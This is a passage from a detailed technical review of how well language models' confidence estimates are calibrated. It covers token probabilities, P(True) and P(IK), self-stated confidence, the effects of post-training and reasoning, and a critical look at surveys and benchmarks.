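| | RoBERTa | 82% → 42% | 0.018 → 0.119 |

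ECE rose in all six cases, but not in proportion to the loss of accuracy. It at least tripled on the tweets, where accuracy barely fell, while RoBERTa remained fairly well calibrated on MNLI despite losing 12 points of accuracy.

BERT's average confidence also fell from SWAG to HellaSwag, by roughly 0.3 or more, while its accuracy fell by 0.45. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most the ECE, so BERT's was at least 0.77 on SWAG and at most 0.47 on HellaSwag. Two older networks without this kind of pretraining were less well calibrated on HellaSwag, with ECEs of 0.40 and 0.20, but they were about as well calibrated as BERT and RoBERTa on the tweets.

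Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the classifier to assign a probability of 0.9 to the right label instead of 1. The resulting lower confidence reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.119 to 0.021 on HellaSwag, where the model was often wrong, but raised it from 0.018 to 0.088 on SWAG, where the model was usually right.

These classifiers chose from a few fixed labels, so different wordings of the same answer were not a problem. For models that generate text, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, concluded emphatically that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering were not well calibrated.

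### Asking the model about its own answers

Two years later Kadavath and colleagues obtained much better results with larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's letter probabilities lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram on multiple-choice questions, including those in LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were difficult for language models at the time, and TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Across the many varied tasks of the BIG-Bench benchmark, the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE, so calibration was not necessarily worse on harder tasks.

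Calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full instead of giving its letter. It improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) instead of none (zero-shot). These examples came from the same test as the question, and a user with unfamiliar material may not have similar ones.

P(True) depended on examples even more. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python programming and LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Zero-shot, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5, although it tended to be higher for correct answers. With 20 examples in the prompt, it was reasonably calibrated. The examples improved AUROC little, so they mainly taught the model how to scale its probabilities. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers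 before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

The same study trained a predictor called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. They then added a small output layer to the model and fine-tuned all of it on these grades, so that a question with 20 correct answers out of 30 should get about 0.67. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. The table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's results on other tasks after training on trivia only and after training on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

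| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK)'s ranking of questions partly carried over from trivia to other tasks. P(IK) trained on trivia separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of P(IK) trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, because P(IK) was low for nearly every question.

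P(IK) was mostly underconfident on the new tasks, whereas people usually worry that models are overconfident on unfamiliar material. On GSM8K, it was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on all four tasks, although the broader training reduced the error. All these tasks were unfamiliar only relative to the graded questions that the researchers used to fit P(IK). About a tenth of the model's pretraining data, for example, was code.

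P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

It is less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with different pretraining data. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right (0.46 versus 0.41 for A, and 0.48 versus 0.41 for B). These differences are small enough that P(IK) may mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model.

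### What post-training changes

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and RLHF that turn a base model into an assistant. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the base model was highly calibrated, and post-training hurt its calibration significantly. The reliability diagrams include the probabilities of all four answer options, not just the chosen one. Kadavath and colleagues note that this method lowers ECE because it counts many wrong options that the model correctly rates as unlikely. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because OpenAI used the same method for both.

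Later work on open models mostly agrees. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that calibration got significantly worse after instruction tuning in every open model it examined. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between responses, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because the first two kinds of training use a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In models that also take images, however, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

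The loss of calibration differs between models and between tests. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the probabilities that two chat models gave to answer letters, with no examples in the prompt. Baichuan2 13B had an ECE of 0.06 on commonsense questions, where it was 71% accurate, and 0.18 on TruthfulQA, where it was 35% accurate. Llama 2 7B had ECEs of 0.15 and 0.23 on the same tests. The gap between models was wider in medicine. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5.

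Some of the lost calibration can be recovered. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked very miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

### Reasoning before the answer

Current models usually write out their working before they answer, so the probability of the answer tokens shows how well the answer fits the working, even if the working is wrong. A model that has mistakenly written that 12 × 7 is 94 will give "94" a probability near 1 as the final answer.

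*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* and *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) appear to be versions of one study, since their abstracts closely match. In the fuller version, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared six estimators on five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. One set, GSMHard, replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones, so the wording stays familiar but the arithmetic is harder. The table gives accuracy and then the ECE of five estimators for two of the models.

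| | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Qwen3 8B, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Answer tokens, ordinary average | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
| Whole response, ordinary average | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

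For Qwen3 8B, the ECE of the answer-token probabilities equals the share of wrong answers on both sets (0.042 and 0.190). This happens when confidence is nearly 1 on every answer, so the low ECE on GSM8K reflects only the model's high accuracy.

For every model and dataset, averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging them over the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small differences that add up. As a response goes on, its average token probability tends to rise if the final answer will be right and to fall if it will be wrong.

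However, some of the advantage may arise only because the estimator's usual confidence happened to be close to Llama's accuracy on GSM8K. Based on Llama's accuracy and ECE, its average confidence over the whole response was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K. On GSMHard it was at most 0.81, and close to that if the model was overconfident throughout. Confidence may therefore have barely changed between the two datasets, while accuracy fell by 47 points.

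The dropout estimator performed best, with the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. It keeps the written response fixed and runs the model over it several times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. If the runs give different probabilities for the answer tokens, confidence is low. But Ma and colleagues chose the share of the network to switch off separately for each model and dataset, so the result does not show how well dropout would work on data it had not been tuned for.

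Nakkiran and colleagues found a different error when they sampled many worked solutions and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Base models were underconfident on GSM8K by this measure. The most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest plurality because mistakes in the working led other samples to a range of different answers. Reasoning can therefore make a model look overconfident or underconfident, depending on whether confidence is estimated from one solution or many.

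### What closed models still reveal

Anyone can compute these estimators for a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, researchers depend on what the company's API returns through its "logprobs" setting, which gives the logarithms of the token probabilities.

OpenAI returns token log probabilities (logprobs) for some models. A user on its developer forum posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* In January 2026, another developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned logprobs with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, requests fail with the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," quoted in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

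OpenAI's *model guidance* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, accordingly lists logprobs among the settings that Astra rejects.

Anthropic and Google both let developers call their models in OpenAI's format, but these interfaces do not return token probabilities. Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field as always empty. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them.

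Probabilities can also be estimated without logits by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. If a model gives an answer in 7 of 10 samples, its estimated probability is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. Fifty samples reduce the error to 0.06 but take five times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on open models, whose logits are available. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, ECE was 0.22 with the letter probabilities and 0.32 with the frequencies of ten samples. Part of the difference may come from using only ten samples, because the most frequent answer's share is on average higher than its true probability.

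## Probabilities a model states about itself

Anyone who can chat with a model can ask it how sure it is, and because this requires no access to logits, it works on closed models. But the reply is generated text like any other. When a model writes "90%", it has given a high probability to the token "90", but the stated 90% need not match the probability it gave to the answer itself.

### Ways of asking

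The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a probability in one reply. A prompt might read "Give your best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right. What is the capital of Australia?", and the model might reply "Guess: Canberra. Probability: 0.95".

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared this with several alternatives. They asked for the answer first and its probability in a second message, with or without written reasoning before the answer. They also asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and used the most probable guess. In the example, the model might give Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.05. The idea of asking for several guesses comes from the finding in psychology that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

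Another method has the model choose a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey that asked 123 people what probability each phrase suggests to them. The other used the model's actual accuracy when it chose each phrase, which requires graded questions.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) added two more methods. In self-probing, the researchers show the model the question and its earlier answer in a new chat and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. In the multi-step method, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning and the researchers multiply them, so five steps at 0.95 give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Xiong and colleagues credit the idea of stated confidence to Lin and colleagues (2022), who trained a model to produce it,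 whereas the two 2023 studies only changed the prompt.

### Two founding studies

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. For comparison, they used ten samples to estimate each model's own probability for its answer, because several of the models did not return token probabilities. The table shows ECE for GPT-3.5.

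| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number afterwards | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning, answer, then number | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrases, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrases, values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

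Across the five models and three question sets, the probability a model stated with its answer had a lower ECE than the sampled probability in 12 of 15 cases. Asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE in 14. But ten samples are a crude substitute for token probabilities, as the comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggested. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, but their results for closed models do not show that stated confidence is better calibrated than actual token probabilities.

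Calibration also depended heavily on the questions. When GPT-4 gave a numerical probability alongside its answer, its ECE was 0.024 on trivia and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are misleading. GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, but it was still overconfident.

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested GPT-3, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, professional law and business ethics. The models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones only a little better than chance.

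The stated probabilities hardly varied with difficulty. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 solved 28% of the GSM8K problems, with an ECE of 0.66, and answered 67% of the business ethics questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.23. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.90 on business ethics, despite the 39-point difference in accuracy.

The two studies are compatible because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another measure, while Xiong and colleagues mostly compared it with whether the answers were correct. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.389, which is better than the other measure's 0.451 but still very poor. The choice of questions also matters, because uniformly high confidence gives a low ECE on easy questions and a high one on hard questions.

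Prompts account for some of the remaining difference. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.66 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, to 23%. Its average confidence was at most 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the basic prompt. The extra guesses therefore lowered the model's stated confidence without better separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

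Xiong and colleagues also compared GPT-3's stated confidence with its token probabilities. Token probabilities were generally better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but the gap was small and most AUROCs were between 0.5 and 0.6. Neither method had a consistently lower ECE. When the prompt asked for several guesses, the probability of the whole response had an ECE of 0.07 on a set of commonsense questions, compared with 0.39 for stated confidence. On business ethics, the ECE was 0.48 for the response probability and 0.18 for stated confidence.

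### What the number reflects

Researchers disagree about where the stated number comes from. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people express confidence, since people also favour round, high numbers. A model would then write "90%" because people often write that when they are confident. Others argue that a model has internal information about whether its answer is right, and that the stated number draws on it. The fact that models round to multiples of five does not show which view is right, because a well-informed person also rounds.

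Researchers have sought better evidence by tracing a model's stated probability to its training data, by altering the model's internal state, and by changing the answer while keeping the question the same.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied models whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the model's reply. They estimated how strongly each text had influenced the stated confidence by comparing the parameter changes that training on the text would produce with those that training on the reply would produce. The texts matched to the question and answer had more influence in about 59% of the comparisons for OLMo 2 7B, but in only 44% for the larger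 OLMo 2 13B, which suggests that the larger model relied more on generic examples of people stating confidence.

This is weak evidence for imitation. The results barely changed when Xia, Schoenegger and Roth left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means the method reveals little about why a model wrote 95% rather than 60%.

The Google DeepMind study *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally at each token. The prompt gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, then a line break and a request to state its confidence. Models process text from left to right, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

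Gemma appears to form a confidence estimate as it finishes an answer and to retrieve that estimate when asked. When researchers replaced the activations at the end of an answer with those from a question on which Gemma had low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Activations from a high-confidence question raised it. When the researchers prevented the model from attending to the question and answer as it wrote its confidence, the output changed no more often than in a control test.

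This estimate is more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence was no better at predicting correctness than the average log probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about whether their answers are correct, but that their stated confidence does not reflect it. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned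 confidence. They fitted a second probe to predict stated confidence, and its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the first (cosine similarity below 0.04).

The perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because two arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated outputs. Miao and Ungar provide stronger evidence with a correction that reads the estimate of accuracy from the activations and moves the stated number towards it. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The activations therefore contained the information about accuracy, at least in a form that a probe trained on graded answers could extract.

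Part of the overconfidence seems to have the same internal source whatever the subject. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. When a model had answered a question wrongly, they replaced its answer with the right one and asked for its confidence again. The confidence rose in some cases, hardly changed in others, and fell sharply in the rest.

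Zhao and colleagues used the cases where the stated probability fell to find the parts of the network that raise it. Removing less than 0.6% of the network's connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen2.5, eight of the ten most important components for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, were also in the top ten for two other question sets, including MMLU, which covers academic subjects.

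Adjusting the ten components lowered Qwen2.5's ECE on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11. For Llama 3.2, stronger adjustment lowered ECE from 0.57 to 0.02, but the model's best Brier score came at a weaker setting, where ECE was 0.06. Adjusting beyond that setting therefore seems to have made the model's probabilities somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewording the instruction and changing the answer

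A model's confidence in an answer should stay the same when the instruction is reworded and change when the answer changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested both on 11 models, including GPT-4o. They asked each question with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured robustness as 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across wordings that led to the same answer.

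For the second test, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Sensitivity is how much more the confidences differ between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group. The table gives averages over the models, with SciQ first and PopQA second.

| | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
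| P(True) | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.17, 0.20 |

Rewording the instruction moved stated confidence by only one or two percentage points, partly because stated confidence varies little in general. Giving a different answer to the same question changed it by only about three to seven points, although two conflicting answers can rarely both be right. P(True) was about four to six times as sensitive to the change of answer.

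The result fits imitation, but it also fits a third possibility, that the number mostly reflects how hard the question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulated an estimator based only on each question's difficulty. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, so a confidence with zero sensitivity to the answer can still be useful. In the experiments on Gemma, the stated number depended on an estimate the model formed before anyone asked for it, which is hard to reconcile with pure imitation. The stated numbers do seem to contain some information about correctness, but a general tendency towards high values hides much of it.

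Larger changes to the prompt affect calibration more than swapping synonyms does. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ was 0.34 when it gave a number after answering and 0.07 when it gave four guesses. But telling the model to adopt a character had little effect. Xiong and colleagues got ECEs of 0.27 and 0.28 with prompts that began "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT", respectively.

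### Reasoning before stating a confidence

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking for written reasoning did not noticeably improve the calibration of stated confidence. Results differ for models trained to reason at length. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a DeepSeek model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56 without reasoning. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

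*Read Your Own Mind* concludes that the model has no hidden information about its uncertainty until it reasons. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can also state an uninformative number when it fails to report information in its activations, as Miao and Ungar found in other models.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models from four families with ordinary models from the same families, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The true count may differ, because two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main tables, which looks like a copying error. The table shows three other pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the ordinary model first.

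| | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

Yoon and colleagues attribute these gains to what the models do while reasoning, such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Higher accuracy cannot explain the gains, because all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA. When Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked the models for their confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Removing the alternatives and corrections from the reasoning made calibration worse. Asking the model to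 reason specifically about its confidence helped only a little.

Despite this improvement, the reasoning models had ECEs of about 0.2 or more on NonambigQA. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59, so their confidence was of little use for finding errors there.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The models were well calibrated on two older tests, where their accuracy was high, but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA (commonsense questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). Specialised prompts, including requests for several guesses, made little difference.

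Mei and colleagues varied how much o3-mini and Claude reasoned. On GPQA, high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. This difference makes sense because more reasoning can solve a science problem but cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and it may produce arguments for a wrong guess.

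They also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. With no correct answers, ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Reasoning can therefore make a model more confident in a mistake, but this analysis excludes the questions that reasoning helped the model get right, so it cannot measure the overall effect.

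Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that do not, whereas Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that already reason. Reasoning usually makes stated confidence better calibrated. Additional reasoning helps as long as it also makes the answers more accurate, which is least likely for rare facts.

Mei and colleagues gave a second copy of each model the original reasoning, asked it to look for flaws and had it state a new confidence. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

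### Confidence in social-science labelling

Social scientists now use language models to score large numbers of texts for qualities such as politeness or emotion, and some keep only the scores the model is confident about. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, checked this practice on 14 such qualities with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models gave each text a score from 0 to 100 and stated the probability that this score was close to the human one, for instance within 10 points.

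Stated confidence was poorly calibrated for every model, with average ECEs from 0.34 for GPT-5 nano to 0.54 for Ministral 8B. Models that agreed more closely with people were not better calibrated. GPT-5 mini's scores had the highest correlation with human scores, 0.61, but its ECE was 0.47.

Wang and colleagues also computed logit-based confidence for the four open models. The geometric mean of the score's token probabilities had ECEs between 0.18 and 0.23, well below those of stated confidence. P(True) was worse than stated confidence for three of the four models. The geometric mean's advantage may be partly luck, because the probability that a model writes exactly "70" is not the probability that the human score lies between 60 and 80. The geometric mean's Brier scores were between 0.23 and 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5.

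Correcting the confidences with 1,000 graded examples for each task brought most ECEs below 0.05. But Wang and colleagues found that the most effective corrections mainly moved all confidences close to the average accuracy, so the confidences did little to distinguish good scores from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues also showed how filtering by confidence can affect a study's conclusions. They had GPT-5 nano score about 4,000 sentences from Federal Reserve meeting minutes for how strongly each favoured tighter monetary policy, then estimated how this stance varied with changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's scores. When they kept only scores with a stated confidence above 90, the slope fell to 0.026, less than a third of the human figure.

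Wang and colleagues attribute the result to miscalibration, but their comparison does not isolate it. Filtering by confidence depends on how the sentences are ranked, so correcting the probabilities without changing the ranking could keep exactly the same sentences. Filtering also changes which sentences count towards each meeting's average, which could alter the slope even if every remaining score were right. Applying the human labels to the same filtered sentences would separate the two effects. The example does show that keeping only the model's most confident labels can give a result further from the human one than keeping them all.

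## What the surveys and large comparisons report

Individual experiments test one method on a few sets of questions, so writers usually turn to surveys for general statements about unfamiliar domains. Most surveys of this field contain no experiments of their own, and a claim in one may summarise a careful measurement, repeat an opinion from an earlier survey or have no source at all. One recent review does include a benchmark with a change of question set, but its tables support only some of the conclusions it draws from them.

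### Claims in the surveys

Liu and colleagues come closest to the general claim when they link unfamiliar topics to high epistemic uncertainty and confident false statements. They cite no study for this and ran no experiment on it, and they don't distinguish logit-based from self-reported probabilities. Their wording also leaves open the main question for calibration, which is whether a model's confidence falls when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that has never seen a fact has high epistemic uncertainty by definition, whatever confidence it gives.

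Some other statements by Liu and colleagues need checking against the original papers. They write that studies found factual errors in over 30% of answers to medical questions, but they cite a 2021 paper that introduced a set of medical exam questions before today's chat models existed. A footnote gives P(IK) as the original name of P(True), although Kadavath and colleagues defined these as two different measures. Liu and colleagues also sort the benchmarks used in this field into five categories: reading comprehension, reasoning and mathematics, factuality, general knowledge, and consistency and ambiguity. None of these categories is based on how rare a question's subject is, what language the question is in, or when the events it covers took place.

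Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that self-reported confidence is worse calibrated in languages with little training data, such as Hindi and Amharic. Their evidence is a single experiment, from a 2023 workshop paper by Krause and colleagues. They also write that models fail to convey their uncertainty when a prompt is at the boundary of what they know. One of the two works they cite for that is itself a survey.

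Shorinwa and colleagues argue, without measurements, that a model's logit-based probabilities might favor a wrong answer that resembles its training data if those data are corrupted or insufficient. They describe a model giving most of its probability to such an answer as a worst case and don't estimate how often it happens. For sampled answers, they give one example. Asked what happened to Google in June 2007, GPT-4 repeatedly answered that the company announced Android, which it did in November of that year. Confidence based on agreement between samples would be high even though the answer is wrong. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is.

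Geng and colleagues ran no experiments and say little about distribution shift. Their most relevant material is a method for detecting it. Ren and colleagues (2022) computed numerical representations of a model's training inputs and outputs, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, and measured how far each new example lay from its centre. A large distance suggests unfamiliar material, but it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is accurate on that material. Geng and colleagues also mention that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail on statements with a negation, so even a small change in wording can make a confidence estimator fail. They say the field still needs a benchmark across tasks and domains.

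*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) experimentally compares representative methods across several datasets and domains. It covers ways of estimating uncertainty but not methods for calibrating confidence. A method can be good at estimating uncertainty in the survey's sense without giving a probability. Of the 35 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods, 13 produce no confidence in a particular answer, so computing a calibration error for them requires a further step.

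### The studies behind the claims

The surveys draw on the same few experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shorinwa et al. cite Kadavath et al. for the claim that probabilities over answer options are well calibrated and improve with model size. Geng et al. and Liu et al. take P(True) from the same paper. Shorinwa et al. also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the claim that RLHF harms calibration, and they repeat Xiong et al.'s finding that stated confidence is mostly given in high, round numbers.

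Tian and colleagues mostly compared stated confidence with how often an answer appeared in ten samples, which, as explained earlier, is a crude substitute for token probabilities. Later papers have also described their finding more broadly. Shorinwa and colleagues cite them as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, similarly write that it is usually better calibrated than a recent model's own probabilities.

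The studies that the surveys cite on distribution shift are even less relevant to the question. Abbasli and colleagues warn that temperature scaling can fail when the data drift, but they cite Ovadia and colleagues, whose experiments included no large language models. Shorinwa and colleagues describe how Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The stated confidence carried over to other kinds of problem but worked best on problems like those in training. Shorinwa and colleagues also report a more encouraging result, in which small classifiers learned to predict a large model's uncertainty from a smaller model's activations and still worked on unseen distributions. Both experiments test whether a learned estimator transfers, not an ordinary model's confidence on rare facts or in a specialist field.

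The choice of questions is also narrow. Kadavath et al., Tian et al. and Abbasli et al. all tested on TriviaQA, which Shorinwa et al. note is widely used. Good results on TriviaQA show only that a method works on questions written by trivia enthusiasts, about facts that are mostly well documented online.

### A benchmark with two sets of factual questions

Abbasli and colleagues combined their review with a benchmark of seven models. The models range from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 because they submitted the work in April 2025 and revised it three times before a journal accepted it in August 2026. The benchmark is the most direct evidence on unfamiliar domains in any of these surveys, since it applies the same methods to TriviaQA, which they treat as in domain, and Natural Questions, which they treat as out of domain. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages that contain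 the answers.

Confidence was computed in three ways. The first is the average likelihood of the answer's tokens when the model answers directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The second is the same likelihood when the model reasons first. For the third, the model chooses a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which is then converted to a number. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 have only this third measure, both with and without reasoning. The table shows how ECE and AUROC changed from TriviaQA to Natural Questions for the likelihood of direct answers and for confidence stated after reasoning.

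| | Likelihood, ECE | Likelihood, AUROC | Stated, ECE | Stated, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 → 0.197 | 0.532 → 0.514 | 0.113 → 0.186 | 0.564 → 0.560 |
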